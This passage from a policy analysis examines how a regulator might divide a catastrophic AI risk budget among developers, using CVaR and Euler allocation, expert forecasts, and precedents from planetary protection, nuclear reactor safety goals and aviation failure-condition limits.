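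Ono and colleagues expect the union bound to be nearly exact in most practical problems, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle won't usually hit another. The bound may be looser for AI developers, because they use similar techniques and could fail for the same reason. A bigger difference is that a single planner sets all the aircraft's limits, so there is no incentive to misreport, while a regulator has to get its information from six companies that would each like a larger share of the total limit.

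### Equal shares, shares by benefit and trade

Equal shares require the least information, but they need a rule about who counts as a developer, or companies would split to get extra shares. The regulator can give one share to each corporate group and reserve the entrants' part for companies with no ties to existing developers. Equal shares are also wasteful if developers differ, because one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year leaves most of its share unused while another might have to abandon a valuable project.

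If the regulator divides the total limit by benefit, the best division is one in which moving a little risk from one developer to another would not increase the total benefit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends something similar within a single developer, with experts weighing the expected benefits of each capability. Doing this across developers is much harder, because each would argue that its own products matter most, and the regulator would have to compare, say, a new medicine with cheaper software.

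Developers could shift the risk between them by trading allowances, without that comparison. Suppose developers A and B each have an allowance of seven points, where a point is a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and each would run a risk of ten points without further safeguards. Removing a point costs A $10 million and B $100 million. If they don't trade, each removes three points, at a total cost of $330 million. If A sells three points of its allowance to B, A removes six points for $60 million and B removes none. The total risk is 14 points either way, and both developers gain at any price between $10 million and $100 million a point.

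Trading works only if the estimates are right. Suppose A's assessor puts its risk at five points when it is really ten. A can sell two points without reducing its risk, and B can then run nine. The estimates add up to 14, but the true total is 19, compared with 17 if A and B had not traded. Developers whose risk has been underestimated will tend to have spare points, and trading lets others use them. Unlike emissions, which can be measured at the chimney, catastrophe risk can't be measured directly. For a first budget, equal shares with little or no trading are probably the safest choice.

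### Developers outside the agreement

The limit doesn't bind a developer that doesn't take part. If a seventh developer stays outside and runs a 1% risk every year, it has a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2050. Even if the six members kept to their 1% budget, the world's total risk would be about 22%.

One response is to subtract the outsiders' risk from the limit and divide the rest among the members. This works only while the outsiders' risk is small. An outsider with a risk of 0.03% a year uses 0.72 percentage points of the 1% limit by 2050, leaving 0.28 for the members. At 0.05% a year it uses 1.2 points, so the total would exceed 1% even if every member shut down. The alternative is to limit only the members' combined risk and publish an estimate of the outsiders' risk next to it. This doesn't limit the total risk, but the members can meet it whatever the outsiders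 do.

Strict shares could also push work to developers outside the scheme. If a member gives up a project with a risk of 1 in 20,000 and an outsider takes it on at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total risk rises. A government can reduce this problem by requiring any developer that sells in its market to hold a share, wherever it is based, though that wouldn't cover a foreign developer that uses its models only internally.

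Political discussion of wider membership is at an early stage. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the UK Treasury, called in September 2026 for a multinational treaty on superintelligent AI. Maxwell also reports that Anthropic had not shared its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with security organisations outside the US, including the UK's AI Security Institute. An international budget would need assessors to whom every member gives access.

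### Dividing a CVaR total

A probability budget treats every catastrophe above the line alike. If the regulator sets the total in CVaR, the usual way to work out each developer's part is *Euler allocation*. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, gives the formula. Each unit's share is its own average loss in the worst α of outcomes for the total:

share of developer i = average of Lᵢ over the worst α of outcomes for L₁ + … + Lₙ

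Suppose two developers face these outcomes in a year, and α is 1%:

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths caused by A | Deaths caused by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | 0.2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| A fails alone | 0.8% | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| B fails alone | 0.8% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No catastrophe | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows make up the worst 1% for the total, so the total CVaR is 0.2 × 8,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 4,000. Over those rows, A averages 0.2 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 3,200 and B averages 0.2 × 4,000 = 800, so the shares add up to the total.

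Measured alone, A has a CVaR of 3,200 and B has a CVaR of 1,600. A's share equals its separate CVaR because its worst years are also the worst years for the total. B's share is half its separate CVaR because the years when it fails alone fall outside the tail. With a subadditive measure, an Euler share never exceeds the separate figure.

The name comes from Euler's theorem on functions that scale in proportion. If every developer's losses doubled, the total CVaR would double, and any measure with this property equals the sum of the developers' marginal contributions. In the example, increasing all of A's losses by 1% raises the total by 32, which is 1% of A's share. Tasche shows that, for smooth measures, this is the only division that reliably identifies which unit to expand. If a unit earns more relative to its share of the risk than the whole earns relative to the total risk, expanding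 it slightly improves the overall return on risk.

Measuring each developer's contribution by how much the total would fall without it gives a different answer. Without A the total CVaR is 1,600, so A adds 2,400. Without B it is 3,200, so B adds 800. These contributions sum to 3,200, which is 800 less than the actual total of 4,000. Tasche proves that, for smooth subadditive measures that scale in this way, such contributions can't add up to more than the total. Marginal risk for AI models is usually defined the same way, so the same shortfall can arise there.

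Euler allocation works badly with VaR. In the example, the total VaR is 1,000, and the total loss is exactly 1,000 only when B fails alone. The method therefore assigns the whole 1,000 to B and nothing to A, although A causes twice as many deaths on average. *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) warns that Euler shares based on VaR aren't monotone, meaning that a larger loss can receive a smaller share, and recommends using the same measure for the total and the shares.

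Even with CVaR, Euler shares make poor limits. If A eliminates its solo failures, the total falls from 4,000 to 2,400, but B's solo failures now enter the worst 1%, so B's share doubles to 1,600 even though B hasn't changed. In the original example, B's share would stay at 800 even if its chance of failing alone rose from 0.8% to 5%. Tasche mentions a criticism that the method doesn't suit large financial institutions with decentralised risk management, and rival developers are more decentralised than any bank.

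A regulator who wants to guarantee a limit on the total CVaR should give each developer a fixed limit on its separate CVaR, because the total can't exceed the sum of those limits, however the losses are related. The Euler shares then show where a reduction would help most. Estimating them requires good data, though, and Tasche reports that Yamai and Yoshiba found estimates of such contributions to be very volatile.

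Shares of the combined CVaR can also be ambiguous when different outcomes have equal losses. For the earlier pair of independent developers at 0.9% each, the combined CVaR is 100.8, but the worst 1% can include only some of the outcomes in which exactly one developer fails. A's share can be anything from 10.8 to 90, depending on which of these outcomes are included. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) shows that shares can still be defined in such cases. For identical developers, the natural choice is 50.4 each.

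*Can a regulatory risk measure induce profit-maximizing risk capital allocations?* (Mohammed, Furman and Su, 2021) explains, for insurers, how the shares can also divide a total set from outside. If the regulator wanted to halve the total CVaR to 2,000, A would get 80%, or 1,600, and B would get 400. But that gives the largest allowance to the most dangerous developer. Mohammed and colleagues also examine a version that averages each unit's percentage of the loss over the tail, instead of comparing average losses. It would give A 90% and B 10%, so changing the formula alone would halve B's allowance to 200.

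### The budget and current estimates

A 1% budget is useful only if developers could plausibly meet it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the results of a survey of experts from May and June 2026. They gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, which is twice the budget.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast AI advances. If progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the risk by 2050 at 1%, which equals the budget, compared with 5% if progress is rapid.

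The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models. Their median is 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Their median for the next 12 months is only 0.01%, well under the 0.042% that an even division of the budget would allow all six developers together in one year. A regulator who checked only the current year would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the median forecast for 2050 is six times the budget.

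Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in September 2026. According to Maxwell, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at over 10%, though he judged the risk from existing models to be low. Spread evenly over ten years and six developers, 10% is 1 in 600 per developer-year, or 24 times the allowance of 1 in 14,400.

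| Estimate | Event | Probability | Multiple of the budget for the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 1% by 2050 | 1 |
| Experts, no scenario specified | More than 10% of people die | 2% by 2050 | 2 |
| Experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 5% by 2050 | 5 |
| Median of four AI models | At least 10% of people die | 6% by 2050 | 6 |
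| Hubinger | All humans die | Over 10% in ten years | Over 24 |

Hubinger's event, extinction, is the narrowest, since every extinction also kills more than 10% of people. His figure could only be higher under the institute's definition, so the difference in definitions makes the disagreement larger.

Other well-known estimates are harder to compare because some refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's as about 20%. Even one person's estimate can change meaning as others repeat it. Scribner describes Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

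Lower thresholds for catastrophe produce far higher probabilities. The institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The union bound is useless here because those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%. A budget can work only for events rare enough that their probabilities add up to well under 100%.

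All these forecasts cover the whole world, including interactions between models and developers outside any agreement, so they should be compared with the full 1%, not the 0.75% left after the reserve. They also include whatever protection the forecasters expect. Some of the experts thought smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before 10% of people died. The forecasts therefore don't measure the risk developers would create without regulation, and a 1% budget might require more than halving that risk even if the experts are right.

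Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". One AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, which is some evidence that AI models forecast well in general. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how this accuracy declines on less conventional questions, and questions about unprecedented catastrophes are among the least conventional.

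### Errors that every estimate shares

The union bound holds for any dependence between catastrophes, but it does not correct errors in the estimates. If every developer's true risk is k times its estimate, the true sum is k times the estimated sum. If a method understated every risk tenfold, each developer could pass with an estimated risk of 1 in 14,400 while the true total reached 9.5%.

Independent errors distort the total much less than shared ones. Suppose each of the 144 estimates has a typical error of half its allowance. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the sum is 0.5% / √144, or about 0.04 percentage points. If all 144 estimates share the same error, the typical error in the sum is 0.5 percentage points, half the budget.

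Shared errors are likely, because assessors will draw on the same few sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies on structured expert judgment because data on realised harm are scarce, and explores using language models where experts are too few. It asks experts for a range as well as a best guess, and combines the ranges by simulation. The result shows how uncertain the experts think they are, but not whether they all share a wrong assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models have a similar limitation. Each does its own research on the web, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), but they may well find the same articles.

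A small chance of a large error shared by all the estimates can add more risk than the whole budget allows. Suppose six developers keep their estimates at 1 in 19,200, and there is a 10% chance that their common method understates risk by a factor of 100. If it does, the true total is 53%. The average over both possibilities is about 6%, eight times the 0.75% that the estimates add up to. The 0.25% reserve would cover such an error only if its probability were below about 1 in 200, and that would leave nothing for new entrants or interactions.

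A regulator can address this risk by paying for a second method that starts from different assumptions, and by investigating any large gap between the two methods' estimates before granting the shares. Hiring more assessors who use the same method can't remove the risk. Checking a common assumption is also good value, since one correction improves all 144 estimates.

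## How space agencies and safety regulators have divided a risk limit

Spacefaring nations adopted a similar risk budget in the 1960s. They accepted a total limit on the chance of contaminating another planet with microbes from Earth, and each nation divided its share among its missions. The budget failed because every estimate relied on the same uncertain number. Nuclear and aviation regulators have also divided risk limits. They have better data, but the units they chose for their limits leave some total risks uncapped.

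### A total limit for each planet

Contamination of Mars threatened science more than people. A microbe carried there could multiply and destroy Martian life before anyone found it, or be mistaken for it. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, responded by capping the risk from each spacecraft. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), a lander could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

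These caps applied to each mission and did not limit the combined risk. Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman, who developed the mathematical model behind the caps, expected 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters to go to Mars. If every mission had been exactly at its cap, the chances would have added up to 0.69%. COSPAR also limited the total chance of contaminating a planet during the whole "period of biological exploration" to 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). Histories disagree about when. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, gives 1964 and the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) gives 1967, while the resolution that the National Research Council quotes is from 1969.

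Each spacefaring nation received a share of the total. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) gives the US share as 0.44 in 1,000 for each planet, which left 0.56 in 1,000 for all other countries combined. A NASA officer then allocated part of the US share to each mission.

*Potential Effects of Recent Findings on Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements* (Schalkowsky, Hall and Kline, 1969) divided the total equally among an assumed 100 flights, which gives each a limit of 1 in 100,000. NASA's actual allocations were unequal. Hall lists 4.5 in 100,000 for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars, and 10 in 100,000 for each of the two Viking launches, which carried landers. Together, the two Viking allocations equalled 45% of the US fraction for Mars. Hall says the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers, because they could often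 comply through reliable guidance alone, without the expensive decontamination that landers needed. NASA thus allocated more risk to the missions for which avoiding it would have cost the most.

Each share depended on a forecast of how many missions would fly. One 1967 study forecast only 64 flights to Mars by 2000, which would have made an equal share more than 50% larger. The end date also changed. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen, 2002) reports that the period of exploration was at first ten years and that COSPAR later set it to end in 1988. By 1981, NASA did not plan to return to Mars until the 1990s, so the period would have ended long before the exploration did. An AI risk budget divided by expected model releases would have the same forecasting problem, and any budget with a fixed end date can expire before the risk does.

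Nations also had to trust each other's figures. *Planetary Contamination II*, a 1967 article in Science, argued that no US restriction could lower the chance of contamination below the level Soviet missions had already created. It proposed limiting the US contribution to a fixed fraction of the Soviet contribution, but acknowledged that this required details of Soviet sterilisation that the US did not have. Like AI rules that measure risk against competitors, this would have let the least careful party set the standard. If Soviet missions had created a 1 in 100 chance of contamination and the fraction were a tenth, the US alone could have used up COSPAR's entire 1 in 1,000 limit.

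### How the growth estimate took over

To show that it was within its allocation, a mission multiplied a series of estimates:

chance of contamination ≈ microbes aboard × chance of surviving the journey × chance of reaching the planet × chance of release × chance of growth

Engineers could measure or test several of these factors. They swabbed spacecraft to count microbes. Boeing put microbes inside pellets of spacecraft material, then smashed some at high speed and sandblasted others to estimate the chance of release. But nobody could test whether a microbe would grow on Mars, so that factor had to be guessed, which limited how reliable the product could be.

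Dividing a mission's allocation by the growth estimate gives roughly the number of live microbes it may release, on average. For an allocation of 1 in 100,000, the estimates of the time imply:

| Growth estimate for one released microbe | Value | Microbes a mission may release |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, used by Schalkowsky and colleagues in 1969 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Mars, recommended in 1970 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
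| Mars, polar caps, 1978 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| Mars, most of the surface, 1978 | Below 1 in 10 billion | Over 100,000 |
| Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, 1978 | Below 1 in 100 trillion | Over 1 billion |

The total limit stayed at 1 in 1,000 throughout. Over eight years, the growth estimate for most of the Martian surface fell by a factor of at least a million, and the permitted number of microbes rose by the same factor. The National Research Council reports that growth estimates varied by a factor of as much as 10 billion between 1964 and 1978.

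Sterns (1999) points out in *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* that the 1978 values removed any need to decontaminate spacecraft bound for the four giant planets. Barengoltz and colleagues calculated that a spacecraft could carry a hundred times the usual number of microbes and stay within its allocation. The scientists who proposed a 1 in 100 trillion chance of growth had concluded that the real chance was nil. Barengoltz and colleagues say the scientists proposed that figure only because NASA had committed itself to proving compliance mathematically.

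Agencies had good scientific reason, not just a financial one, to lower the growth estimate for Mars, because the Viking landers had found no organic matter in the soil and signs of a strong oxidising agent. Estimates for parts of Mars also stayed high enough to require active decontamination, and no Mars mission ever flew under the 1978 figures. But Sterns considers later relaxations premature, because Viking's search for life was inconclusive and nobody collected new data on the surface for more than twenty years afterwards. Whether or not the changes were justified, the limit no longer constrained anything by itself, since whoever set the growth estimate also decided how clean a spacecraft had to be.

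Step-by-step models of AI misuse can fail in the same way. If experts disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the probability of one step, the product of the steps' probabilities also varies by a factor of 1,000, however well they know the others. An independent assessor only partly solves this problem. NASA's planetary protection officer had to approve the values that each mission used but had no better way of measuring microbial growth than the engineers did.

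### Spore counts instead of probabilities

By the early 1980s, the scheme had few defenders. A committee of the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, called it "inappropriate" to assign numerical probabilities to things that are "qualitatively unknown". Barengoltz and colleagues added that the allocations depended on guesses about future missions, and that each new project was negotiating its own requirements and would often seek waivers. They proposed dropping the probability of contamination from the basic policy. NASA presented COSPAR with a new approach in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984.

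The new policy sorts missions into categories by target and type. A mission to a body of no biological interest has no requirements, while a Mars lander must keep its microbes below a fixed number. Under the rules in force in 2006, a lander that wasn't looking for life could carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, and at most 300 per square metre. These were the levels Viking had reached before its final sterilisation. A lander looking for life had to reduce the total to about 30, or at least sterilise the parts that handled samples to that standard.

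AI developers made a similar choice when they adopted capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds. But a limit that is easier to test still relies on an estimate of risk. The National Research Council notes that a spore limit assumes some value for the chance of growth without stating it. Spore counts are also incomplete, because the standard test finds only microbes that grow in a laboratory dish within three days, and cultivation can miss up to 99% of a microbial population.

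The 1984 guidelines also eliminated the overall limit on contamination, according to Tennen. Ten landers may each carry 300,000 spores, and no rule requires anyone to add up the total of 3 million.

Some probability limits survived, but they restart with each mission. Under the 2006 rules, a Mars orbiter could skip special decontamination if its chance of hitting the planet was at most 1% in the 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the 50 years after launch. If ten orbiters launched in different years each have exactly a 5% chance, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one hits Mars within its own 50 years is about 40%. An impact wouldn't necessarily contaminate the planet. But orbiters are exempt from cleaning because they are supposed to stay up until the search for life is over, and the chance that one comes down sooner can keep growing with each launch, just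 as total risk can keep growing under a yearly cap.

### Per reactor or per site

Nuclear regulators have argued for decades about what a risk limit should cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the early US proposals, most of which set limits per reactor-year. In 1973, regulatory staff suggested keeping the frequency of serious accidents below 1 in a million per reactor-year. A hundred reactors at that limit would together have a serious accident about once in 10,000 years.

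One proposal from 1980 limited cancer deaths per unit of electricity generated. It set a goal of fewer than two deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year, and a ceiling of ten. An operator can't loosen such a limit by dividing one reactor into several, because the total electricity stays the same, but the number of permitted deaths still grows as the country generates more nuclear power.

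The Commission's 1986 goals protect people who live near a nuclear plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of accidental death, and nuclear operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. But someone may live near several reactors, and in 2005 the Commission had to decide how to count those reactors.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff proposed adding up the risk from all the new reactors at a site and leaving out the old ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews the Commission's work, disagreed in its *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005). It argued that the risk to neighbours should logically include every reactor, and that the Commission should approve no new reactors at a site that already exceeds the safety goals. It would let sites with no plans to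 expand carry on as before.

Two members, Powers and Sieber, objected that this would keep out the safest reactors and that their colleagues had ignored the finite life of old plants. Suppose two old reactors each expose neighbours to 60% of the permitted risk, and a new one would add 5%. The site is already at 120%, so the committee's rule would block the new reactor but let the two old ones run indefinitely. If one of the old reactors closed in five years, the site would then be at 65% with the new reactor running.

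An AI budget can produce the same result if established developers use it up and a safer newcomer has to stay out. A regulator could respond by reducing the established developers' shares when a newcomer arrives. That is easier with a share that lasts a few years than with a reactor that is already built.

### Why small modules sharpen the dispute

Small modular reactors make the choice of unit matter more, because a site can have many of them. The committee's example was a pebble-bed reactor sold as a package of eight modules. Members were considering a limit on core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel, of 1 in 100,000 a year for new designs:

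| The limit applies to | Limit for each module | Highest chance of core damage at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Each module | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 12,500 a year |
| The package of eight | 1 in 800,000 a year, if divided equally | 1 in 100,000 a year |

Some members wanted the limit to cover the whole package of modules, so that new reactors would offer the same safety whatever their size. They also doubted that analysing one module alone would be very meaningful, since the modules might affect each other. Other members preferred a limit per module, because a designer can make a module so small that it never holds enough radioactive material for a large release.

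The argument from size is strong for reactors. Suppose a large reactor could release 800 units of radioactive material and each of eight modules could release 100. If the large reactor and each module have the same 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing everything, the eight modules together have the same average release as the large reactor, however their failures are related. If the failures are independent, small releases are more frequent. If one earthquake would destroy all eight modules, their site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing 800 units, the same as the large reactor.

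This defence of per-unit limits doesn't apply to AI developers, because a small developer doesn't necessarily cause a small catastrophe. If eight small companies each release a model that could help someone start a pandemic, a pandemic started with any of those models could kill as many people as one started with a large company's model.

The argument for counting a whole site does carry over to AI. The committee added up the risk from a site's reactors because they all endanger the same neighbours. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI could reach anyone, so all developers endanger the same people. By the committee's logic, the regulator should add up the risk from all developers, wherever they are.

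Analysts also need to know which units could fail together. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut off power and cooling, and three reactors melted down. An analyst who studied each reactor separately could have estimated its chance of a meltdown correctly without learning how likely all three were to melt down together.

Even a site limit does not cap the national total. It limits the risk to each neighbour, and most sites have different neighbours, so total deaths can rise with the number of sites. The committee cited an estimate of about one early death and 90 later cancer deaths a year from all US reactors. It considered these numbers small next to the 100,000 accidental deaths and 500,000 cancer deaths from other causes, but still thought goals for society as a whole could be worth adding.

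### One in a billion for each failure

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each *failure condition*, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the whole aircraft. AMC 25.1309, the European regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, gives the derivation:

1. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
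2. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse, so its systems together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing the total equally among them gives one in a billion per hour for each.

Aircraft safety guidance divides a total risk target equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. The shares add up to the target, so by the union bound the total risk stays within it if each condition meets its limit. The guidance explains that nobody can tell whether a design meets the total until someone has analysed all its systems together. With fixed shares, the engineers designing the brakes don't have to wait for those designing the autopilot. But the guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary,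 and if an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times the target.

The limit also doesn't depend on how many aircraft there are or how many hours they fly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. If their systems cause one serious accident per 10 million hours, the fleet averages 0.3 such accidents a year. With 5,000 aircraft, it averages 1.5. A passenger on a given flight is at no greater risk in the larger fleet, which is a good reason to measure risk per hour when the people in danger are mostly those who chose to fly. This reason is weaker for AI, because most of the people in danger would be bystanders, whose risk depends on how much all developers do in total.

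Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft can fly on any one of them, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. A shared flaw can make this calculation wrong. If all three run the same software, and a bug stops it once in a million hours, the true risk is about a thousand times the limit. Partly for this reason, the European rule also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

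An AI developer could apply the same arithmetic to layers of safeguards. Three filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion if their mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because an attacker looks for requests that defeat all three. A rule requiring at least two safeguards against any catastrophe is easier to check than the combined probability, and it remains useful when the estimates are wrong.

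### The data behind the estimates

Aviation regulators could start with a total risk because they already had a record of accidents. The record also lets them correct mistakes. If engineers had underestimated a risk tenfold, the fleet of 5,000 aircraft in the example would have 15 accidents a year instead of 1.5, and regulators would notice within months.

Nuclear regulators have less evidence to work from. They have long records for pumps, valves and other components of ordinary water-cooled reactors, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that these records apply only in part to other designs, and that some new components had almost no reliability data. Analysts had also assumed that operators would have no trouble working out what was happening in the reactor under certain conditions, which the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania proved wrong.

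Given the weak data, Powers and Sieber doubted that anyone could yet do the calculations needed to compare a plant with the safety goals, but they thought the comparison mattered less than the analysis behind it. In their experience, every improvement in the methods revealed dangerous configurations that nobody had foreseen, and engineers could often remove these with modest effort. An assessment of AI risk could also be valuable for finding such problems, even if its final probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

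The data on AI catastrophes are most like the data on microbes on Mars. Evaluators can measure some steps, such as how often a model gives correct instructions for a dangerous procedure, much as NASA could count spores. They have no record of the final steps, in which someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe or the model escapes control. Smaller incidents may help evaluators estimate how likely these steps are, but probably only for catastrophes that develop in the same way.

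A regulator can at least limit how much the result depends on the least certain estimate. It could fix a cautious value for that estimate in advance, publish the evidence that would justify changing it, and require some safeguards whatever the calculation shows. The Space Science Board and COSPAR did something like the last of these in the late 1970s, when they recommended that engineers assemble spacecraft for the outer planets in clean rooms even though the calculation required no precautions.
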